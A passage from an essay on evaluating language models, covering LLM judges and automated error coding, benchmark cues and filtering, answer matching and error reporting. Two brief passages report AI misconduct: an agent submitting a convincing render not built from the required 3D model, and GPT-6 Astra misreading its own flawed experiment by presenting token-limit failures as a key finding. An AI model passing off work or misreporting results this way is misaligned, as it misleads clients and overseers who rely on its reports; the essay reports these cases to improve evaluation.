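Chen and colleagues kept only the second finding. They withdrew their inference from the keyword counts that pronunciation and reference skills needed special tools. The second finding is also less secure than it looks from the matching percentages, because two coders can each assign 36% of the items to a category without choosing the same items. Both coders also read the evaluator's feedback instead of judging the items themselves, so if the evaluator misdiagnosed an item, they would agree on the wrong reason.

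The language model is probably the better coder of the two, but nobody compared its coding with people's. To use a model this way, a researcher should first have people write a codebook and code a sample of errors. The prompt should then include the whole codebook, as a new human coder would receive it, and a "none of these" option. The model in this study chose that option for 21% to 43% of the rejected items, depending on the format, and would otherwise have had to put them in a category that didn't fit.

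It helps to give the model one error at a time, with the full item and answer, and to have it copy out the passage that supports its choice so that a person can check it quickly. The researcher should revise the prompt on one set of human-coded errors and measure agreement on another, for the same reason that benchmarks separate training items from test items.

Overall agreement is a poor measure when one category is much more common than the rest. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller language model on about 40,000 of the evaluator's verdicts. It agreed with the evaluator on 93.4% of new items, but the evaluator had passed 93.3% of those items, so a program that always answered "pass" would have done almost as well. The trained model caught only 8.3% of the failures. A later version caught 63.1%, but the evaluator had failed only 15.2% of the items that this version flagged. Researchers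 should therefore report, for every category, the share of the human-coded cases that the model found and the share of the model's cases that people accepted.

A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that its judgments are sound, because a coder can consistently apply a standard that nobody else shares. When the commercial evaluator scored multiple-choice items again, its verdict changed on only 6.2% of them. But three models from other companies agreed with it only weakly on a sample of items, with a kappa of about 0.13 once the sample was weighted to match the real share of failures. They also agreed weakly with one another.

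### Scores that fell apart on reading

Researchers also use language models as judges to score answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes what activates a particular feature inside a language model. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each description from 0 to 1 against a reference description. The researchers then read 100 descriptions that scored zero.

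| Reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference description was wrong or vague | 43.5% |
| The system was plainly wrong | 27% |
| The system was wrong on a feature that is very rarely active | 18% |
| The judge was wrong | 11% |

One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The system correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the judge gave the system a zero because the reference description was about technical terms in computing.

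Li and colleagues emphasize that only 27% of the zeros were genuine, unexplainable errors. The figure rises to 45% with the rarely active features, which they also count as errors of the system, so more than half of the zeros were still undeserved. They infer that the automatic scores may be too low. But they read only zeros, and correcting a zero can only raise a score, just as correcting labels only where a model disagreed with them can only raise the model's accuracy. Some of the high scores may also be too generous, because the judge's instructions were to choose the top rating when unsure between the top two.

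They had checked the judge against a person beforehand on 100 pairs of descriptions. For each pair, both chose the better description or called a tie. The two agreed on 64 pairs, or 81.25% with partial credit for near misses. This tested only ranking, so a judge that marked every description too harshly could easily pass, and the result gave little warning about the zeros.

The same weakness caused a much larger error in the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans and advertisements, to a standard a client would accept. People normally judge the work. For *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge that opens the files and inspects the work. The center set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about as much work by four older models as people had, then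 applied it to two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

A little algebra shows what happened. Let q be the share of projects that people would accept, s the share of those that the judge also accepts, and f the share of unacceptable projects that the judge wrongly accepts. The judge then reports:

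qs + (1 − q)f

For the older models this came to about 3%, so f can't have been much above 3%. For GPT-5.5, f must have been at least 12%, even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted. The judge became at least four times as likely to accept bad work, probably because the newer models' bad work looks better. A judge validated on one generation of models may therefore fail on the next, and recalculating the old threshold would not reveal the failure.

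The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was much less reliable at measuring how much they differed. Opus 4.8 completed a third more projects than GPT-5.5 by the human count, but only 5% more by the judge's count.

The formula applies to categories of error too. Suppose a category accounts for 5% of errors, and a model finds 90% of those cases but also wrongly adds 10% of the other errors. The measured share will be 14%. The overestimate is largest for rare categories, because more errors lie outside them and can be wrongly added.

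### Successes that need reading

Some work that looks acceptable is not what the client asked for. In one architecture project, an AI model submitted a convincing picture that wasn't made from the 3D model it was supposed to show, and the 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety points out that catching this requires opening the 3D file and examining the geometry, and that current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. An automated judge has the same difficulty with the software as the agents it grades.

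If the judge had accepted the work, reading errors would not expose a case like this. Someone also has to read successes, and for agents that means reading the transcript, the record of what the agent did, as well as the finished product. This takes time, since each agent had up to 24 hours per project. A language model can help by searching transcripts for steps that don't fit the instructions, which a person can then read first. The person should also read some steps the model did not flag, to find out what it misses.

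Models can misread even their own results. Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the same model had analyzed the errors, it might well have classified the empty answers as different kinds of inability.

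For this reason, people should decide whether a failure comes from the system, the label or the setup, at least until they have read enough cases of each kind to trust the pattern. They should also write the categories and read whatever the model puts under "none of these", since any new kind of error will probably end up there.

### Hand grading at Epoch AI

A model can lead on benchmarks and still do work that an employer would not accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

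The index and the hand grading can still agree on how models compare. A month earlier, the previous versions of both models scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives them similar index scores, 166 and 164. But the index scores alone don't show whether either model's work was good enough to use.

Equal scores don't prove that the two models were equally good, though. The October test used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varied by about 25 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference would be 7.5 points, and a test of this size could miss a real gap of 10 points.

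The percentages are the share of points on a grading list that the work satisfied, and as Hong and colleagues explain, those may be the easy points. In October, all of the models' work would have been rejected or sent back if a human employee had submitted it.

### What to demand of an automated analysis

Suppose a language model sorts 3,000 errors and puts 40% of them in one category. People then sort a random 200 of the 3,000. In this sample, the model put 82 errors in the category (41%) and people put 56 there (28%). The model's share is 13 points too high in the sample, so the best estimate for all 3,000 is 40 − 13 = 27%.

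This correction works however inaccurate the model is, provided that the 200 errors coded by people are a random sample of those the model sorted and the human codes are sound. The model helps more when it disagrees with people less often. Suppose that, among the 200, the model puts 30 errors in the category that people leave out, and people put in 4 that the model leaves out. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 from the human codes alone, so having the model sort all 3,000 errors has made the estimate only slightly more precise.

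If the model and the human coder disagreed on only 8 of the 200 errors, 4 in each direction, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Getting a standard error that small by hand coding alone would take about 1,000 errors. Automated coding is therefore worth the trouble when the model is nearly as good as a person at coding that category, and the only way to find out is to have people code a sample.

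Before relying on a percentage from an automated analysis, a reader should look for the following:

- The definitions, the full prompt and the exact version of the model that did the coding.
- A random sample coded by people who had not seen the model's codes, drawn from the errors of the system being studied and not from an older one.
- For each category, how many of the human-coded cases the model found and how many false ones it added.
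- The corrected percentage with its interval, next to the raw one.
- The share of errors that fit no category.
- The same coding applied to some correct answers.

If an analysis has no human-coded sample, its categories may still help in choosing which errors to read, but its percentages shouldn't be used to decide which problem to fix first.

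## Repairing the benchmark and reporting the result

Researchers can correct wrong gold labels one at a time. Spurious cues are harder to repair because the fault is in the dataset as a whole, not in any one item. Attempted repairs include balancing the labels, filtering out items that a model solves too easily, and removing the answer options.

### Balancing the labels

Researchers balance a dataset by adding or removing items until a cue occurs equally often under every label. The second version of VQA, a set of questions about pictures, pairs each question with another picture that calls for a different answer. A program that sees only part of the item can't get both versions right, as with Niven and Kao's negated claims in the argument task (ARCT).

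Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove every spurious pattern unless it also removes what the model is supposed to learn. They give an example of a training set with four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once under each label, so no single word helps predict the label. But a model can still memorize the four pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Researchers could balance the pairs too, by adding a copy of each phrase with the opposite label, but then nobody could learn anything from the set. The same happens with longer texts if researchers balance every combination of words.

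The argument is valid, but it depends on a very broad definition of a spurious pattern. Gardner and colleagues hold that any association between a single word and a label is spurious, and Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to combinations of words. The longest combination is the whole text, which is supposed to determine the label. If a pattern is spurious only when it isn't part of the skill being tested, researchers can leave the other associations in the benchmark.

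Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a dataset can be free of spurious patterns and still teach a model something useful. ARCT suggests that it can be free of patterns within one part of an item, since someone who follows the argument can still answer the balanced items. But cues that link a claim to a warrant remained after balancing, so they are right that balancing seldom removes every spurious pattern.

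They also object that balancing removes useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A fully balanced training set would contain as many unhappy recipients as happy ones, so a model couldn't learn this default from it.

That is a good objection to balancing a training set, but the model doesn't learn from a test set, so balancing one doesn't remove any knowledge. It does change what the score means. Suppose gifts please the recipient 95% of the time in ordinary text and 50% of the time in a balanced test set. A model that always assumes the recipient is pleased would score 95% on ordinary text and 50% on the balanced test. Researchers should report both scores, because the first is a better guide to how often the model will be right in use and the second shows that it ignores the context.

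### Filtering out the easy items

Balancing works best for cues that somebody has already identified. In adversarial filtering, a classifier searches for the cues instead of a person. *SWAG* (2018) used this method to build a multiple-choice test in which a model reads a video caption and picks the caption that came next. The right answer is the real next caption, and a language model wrote many more wrong answers than the test needed.

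The researchers split the items at random and trained a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. They then ran the classifier on the other part and replaced the generated endings it easily classified as generated with others from the surplus. They repeated this with new splits until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling. Finally, people removed any generated endings that seemed realistic.

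SWAG's classifier combined four simple models of style, which used features such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from 60% to about chance. But BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. The filter had removed the patterns that four simple models could detect, but BERT could detect others.

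They then reran the filter with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell much below 75%, because too few of the surplus endings were convincing replacements. On endings from GPT, a stronger language model, accuracy fell below 30%. Adversarial filtering therefore needs both a classifier that can find the cues and a language model that can write endings without them.

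Zellers and colleagues used BERT and GPT to build HellaSwag, which includes passages from the how-to site WikiHow. One of its wrong endings is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and BERT 47.3%, but about two years later the best model reached 93%.

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe similar rises on six filtered datasets and attribute them to models finding increasingly subtle cues. The scores alone can't establish this, since they would also rise if models had become better at the task. Testing models on only part of the input gives better evidence. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on the answer options of several benchmarks without the questions. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, so cues in the answer options are enough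 to answer most of that benchmark's items.

Developers still often report HellaSwag scores for new models. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the benchmark's faults, including nonsensical text and items that a model can answer without the context. It introduces GoldenSwag, a filtered version that keeps about 1,500 of roughly 10,000 items. When prompted models see only the options, they do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended. But after Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, six points higher than on HellaSwag. Even if they scored only half of the GoldenSwag items, the standard error would be about one point, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

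The two results are compatible, because only the trained model could learn how real endings differ from generated ones in this dataset, and the filtering didn't remove that difference. The filtering may even have increased the difference by discarding nonsensical real endings that looked machine-written, though this is only a guess. GoldenSwag is probably a better test than HellaSwag for prompted models, but a worse one for models trained on its items.

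Adding more wrong options can also backfire. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy after training on the options, along with kappa, which adjusts for the different numbers of options.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA (new version) | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
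| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options. The two accuracies look alike, but allowing for chance, the options in MMLU-Pro give away nearly twice as much. The classifier has probably learned to recognize some of GPT-4 Turbo's writing. (The two benchmarks also have partly different questions, which may explain some of the gap.)

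### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues recommend giving the model only the question and letting it answer in its own words, so that it can't exploit cues in the options. A second language model, the matcher, then checks whether this answer means the same as the reference answer, the correct option from the multiple-choice version. The matcher doesn't have to solve the problem, so its task is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

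They first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where a program can check free-form answers by fixed rules. They scored one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and compared each verdict with the program's. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which has the same scale as kappa.

| Way of scoring | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to the reference | 0.98 |
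| Qwen3-1.7B matches the answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

A very small matcher with the reference answer did far better than a large judge without it. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the program disagreed, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself. Not all of these cases involve spurious cues, since a model guessing among four options would be right on a quarter of the problems it couldn't solve. Chandak and colleagues also noticed that models often work out an answer, fail to find it among the options, and try again, which is a sensible use of the options.

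For questions with answers in ordinary language, the study used human graders to mark free answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. On GPQA-Diamond, models scored more than 20 points lower with free answers than on multiple choice, and the best reached 60%. Several models also changed places in the ranking, which suggests that even the ranking can depend on the format. Hardt, who also worked on this study, has argued that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them.

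Matching doesn't have to cost more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options. The main drawback is that many questions don't work without their options. For example, "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of right answers if no options are listed. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough and that had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several at once.

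Matching also doesn't correct wrong gold labels. The human graders and the matchers compared the answers with the same references, so high agreement between them isn't evidence that the references are right.

### Do repaired benchmarks predict more?

A repaired benchmark has fewer known faults, but it may not be better at predicting how models do on other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Gevers and Daelemans tested this with 23 open-weight models from six families. They compared four benchmarks of everyday reasoning, including HellaSwag, with repaired versions of each, including GoldenSwag. They checked how well each version's ranking of the models matched their ranking on eight other tasks, such as working out what a person with a false belief will do.

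Three of the four repairs left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. The models' ranking on WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with their results on the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for their ranking on WinoWhat. Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable evidence that any repaired version predicted results on the other tasks better than its original.

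The original benchmarks weren't good predictors either. A model's rank differed by six places on average between a benchmark and another task. The average would be 7.7 if the two rankings of 23 models were unrelated. The benchmarks predicted only two of the eight tasks fairly well, the one about false beliefs and one about physical events.

This is good evidence that cleaning a benchmark doesn't automatically make it more useful for choosing a model, but weak evidence that repairs make no difference. With 23 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.75, so the study could detect only large improvements. Some of the other tasks were also very small, one with only 31 items. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and even a flawed test will usually rank the largest above the smallest, so a comparison of similar models would be more informative.

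The scoring method is another reason for caution. Gevers and Daelemans took the option with the highest average log-probability as the model's answer, so that they could treat all the tasks alike. Chandak and colleagues found that a similar method agreed with correctness barely better than chance, although they tested it on only one model and only on mathematics.

Repairing a benchmark shouldn't change the ranking if all the models benefit equally from a cue, but it can still change what a score of 90% means. It is therefore worth publishing scores on both the original and repaired versions and explaining what changed between them.

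### How rarely papers report errors

Readers can interpret a flawed benchmark sensibly if they know its flaws, but papers seldom describe them. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) checked how often researchers reported errors in papers from three conferences on natural language generation (NLG), the part of NLP concerned with producing text. They had planned to classify the errors that NLG systems make, but found too few reports to do so.

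| Conference year | Papers presenting a system | Mention any error | Include an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 5 |

Only 7% of the papers had an error analysis. The often-cited 11% is the figure for 2020 alone. In a later review of papers from 2021, the share was about 23%, so it may be rising, but that review also covered other conferences.

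In *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* (2023), van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues surveyed researchers about what would make them more likely to analyze errors. Of the 32 who answered, 26 chose more time, 24 more money and 24 more attention from reviewers. Fewer, 16 of 31, chose a higher page limit.

People who answer a survey about error analysis probably care about it more than most. Of the 37 who said whether they had ever done one, 25 had, a much larger share than the conference papers suggest. Even so, nine respondents somewhat agreed both that the work is enjoyable and that it is tedious. Their answers suggest that reviewers could change the practice with fairly little effort, by asking for error analyses and giving credit for them.

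Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and made eight recommendations, including error analysis. They reason that if a model's errors are failures of the skill being tested, the benchmark is probably measuring that skill. If the errors have some other cause, such as a required answer format, the benchmark may need changing. This check is useful, but it will miss most shortcuts that produce correct answers.

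Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers included evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These shares are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale similar to kappa).

Conferences already require authors to complete checklists, which would be an obvious place to ask about cues and labels. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and grouped their criticisms of evaluation into 22 concerns. They then looked for these concerns in the checklists of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

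| Concern | ACL checklist | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| How the data were split | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability of statistical tests | Yes | Yes |
| Contamination | Yes | No |
| Annotation artifacts | No | No |
| Whether the gold labels are right | No | No |
| Whether the test measures the intended skill | No | No |
| Concerns covered, out of 22 | 8 | 6 |

An author can therefore answer every question on either checklist without having looked for a cue or read a gold label. Dhar and colleagues offer their own checklist, with a question for each of the 22 concerns, but nobody has validated it for scoring papers.

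They also report that none of the papers in their collection from 2022 to 2024 discussed annotation artifacts. This doesn't mean that researchers had lost interest, because the collection has only 80 papers from those years and omits at least one relevant study, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2024 search for cues in 19 benchmarks.

### A model report

A useful report can fit on one page. The example below uses an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions about rental contracts. Each question has four options, one of which is longer than the others.

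| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% (95% interval 83.7% to 88.0%) |
| Options only | 43.0% (always picking the longest option: 40.0%; chance: 25.0%) |
| Accuracy by cue direction | Longest option right: 372 of 400 (93.0%). Longest option wrong: 488 of 600 (81.3%) |
| Verdicts on a random 70 of the 140 mismatches | Model wrong 42, gold label wrong and model right 14, both answers defensible 7, program misread the answer 4, undecided 3. Two readers, kappa 0.74 |
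| Causes of the model's 42 errors | Missed an exception later in the contract 19, confused the landlord's duties with the tenant's 11, miscounted days 8, other 4 |
| Check of a random 100 of the 860 matches | Gold label wrong on 2. Nine questions depended on a later exception |
| Wrong gold labels in the benchmark | About 4.5% (3% to 9%) |
| Corrected accuracy | 87.9% (about 83% to 91%) |
| Example of a model error | The contract allows pets except above the third floor. The model told a tenant on the fifth floor that a cat was allowed |
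| Example of a label error | The contract requires 60 days' notice. The gold label is 30 days, and the model answered 60 |

Readers can use the interval for accuracy to decide which differences between models to ignore. If another model scored 87% on this benchmark, that score alone would be little reason to prefer it.

The options-only score shows that someone could do much better than chance without reading the question, and that option length could account for most of the advantage. To learn whether the model itself relies on length, a reader needs the split by cue direction. The gap between the groups is 11.7 points, with a standard error of about two, so the model probably favors long options, unless the questions in one group are easier.

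A reader can also estimate how much the cue adds to the score. Without the cue, the longest option would be right on 25% of the items instead of 40%. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 0.25 × 93.0 + 0.75 × 81.3, or about 84%, so the cue raises this model's score by less than two points.

The verdicts show that at least a quarter of the mismatches were not the model's fault. A developer can use the causes to decide what to work on, but the order of the two most common causes is uncertain because the difference between 19 errors and 11 could be due to chance. Later exceptions affected 27% of the mismatches in the sample but only 9% of the matches, so they probably make questions harder for the model.

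Readers need a rule for errors that fit two categories. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a sports report that credits player A with two points, when A scored one and B scored two. The system may have got either the number or the name wrong, and the text doesn't show which. Their suggestions include counting such cases separately or deciding in advance which category takes priority. The write-up should include the rule the readers followed.

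The corrected accuracy combines both samples. In the 70 mismatches, the model was right on 18 (14 with wrong labels and 4 that the program misread), which implies about 36 of all 140. In the 100 matches, its answer matched a wrong gold label on 2, which implies about 17 of all 860. The estimate is 860 + 36 − 17 = 879 right answers out of 1,000. The seven items with two defensible answers keep their original labels, and crediting the model for them would add 1.4 points.

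The corrected figure is less biased than the original but less precise. Most of the uncertainty comes from the matches, because 2 wrong labels in 100 are compatible with a true error rate between 0.6% and 7%. Reading more matches would make the estimate more precise, even though nearly all of them will be correctly labeled.

At three minutes an item, reading all 170 items takes each reader eight and a half hours. If there isn't time for that, the report should still include the accuracy with its interval, the options-only score and the split by cue direction, since they require no reading. Verdicts for a random sample of 30 mismatches are also worth including, and take each reader an hour and a half. If a fifth of the mismatches have wrong labels, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include some.

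The corrected accuracy should be the first line to cut, because it requires checking the matches as well as the mismatches. The detailed causes can be cut next, because 30 mismatches are too few to rank them. Publishing the model's answer to every item takes almost no time and lets someone else read through the answers later.
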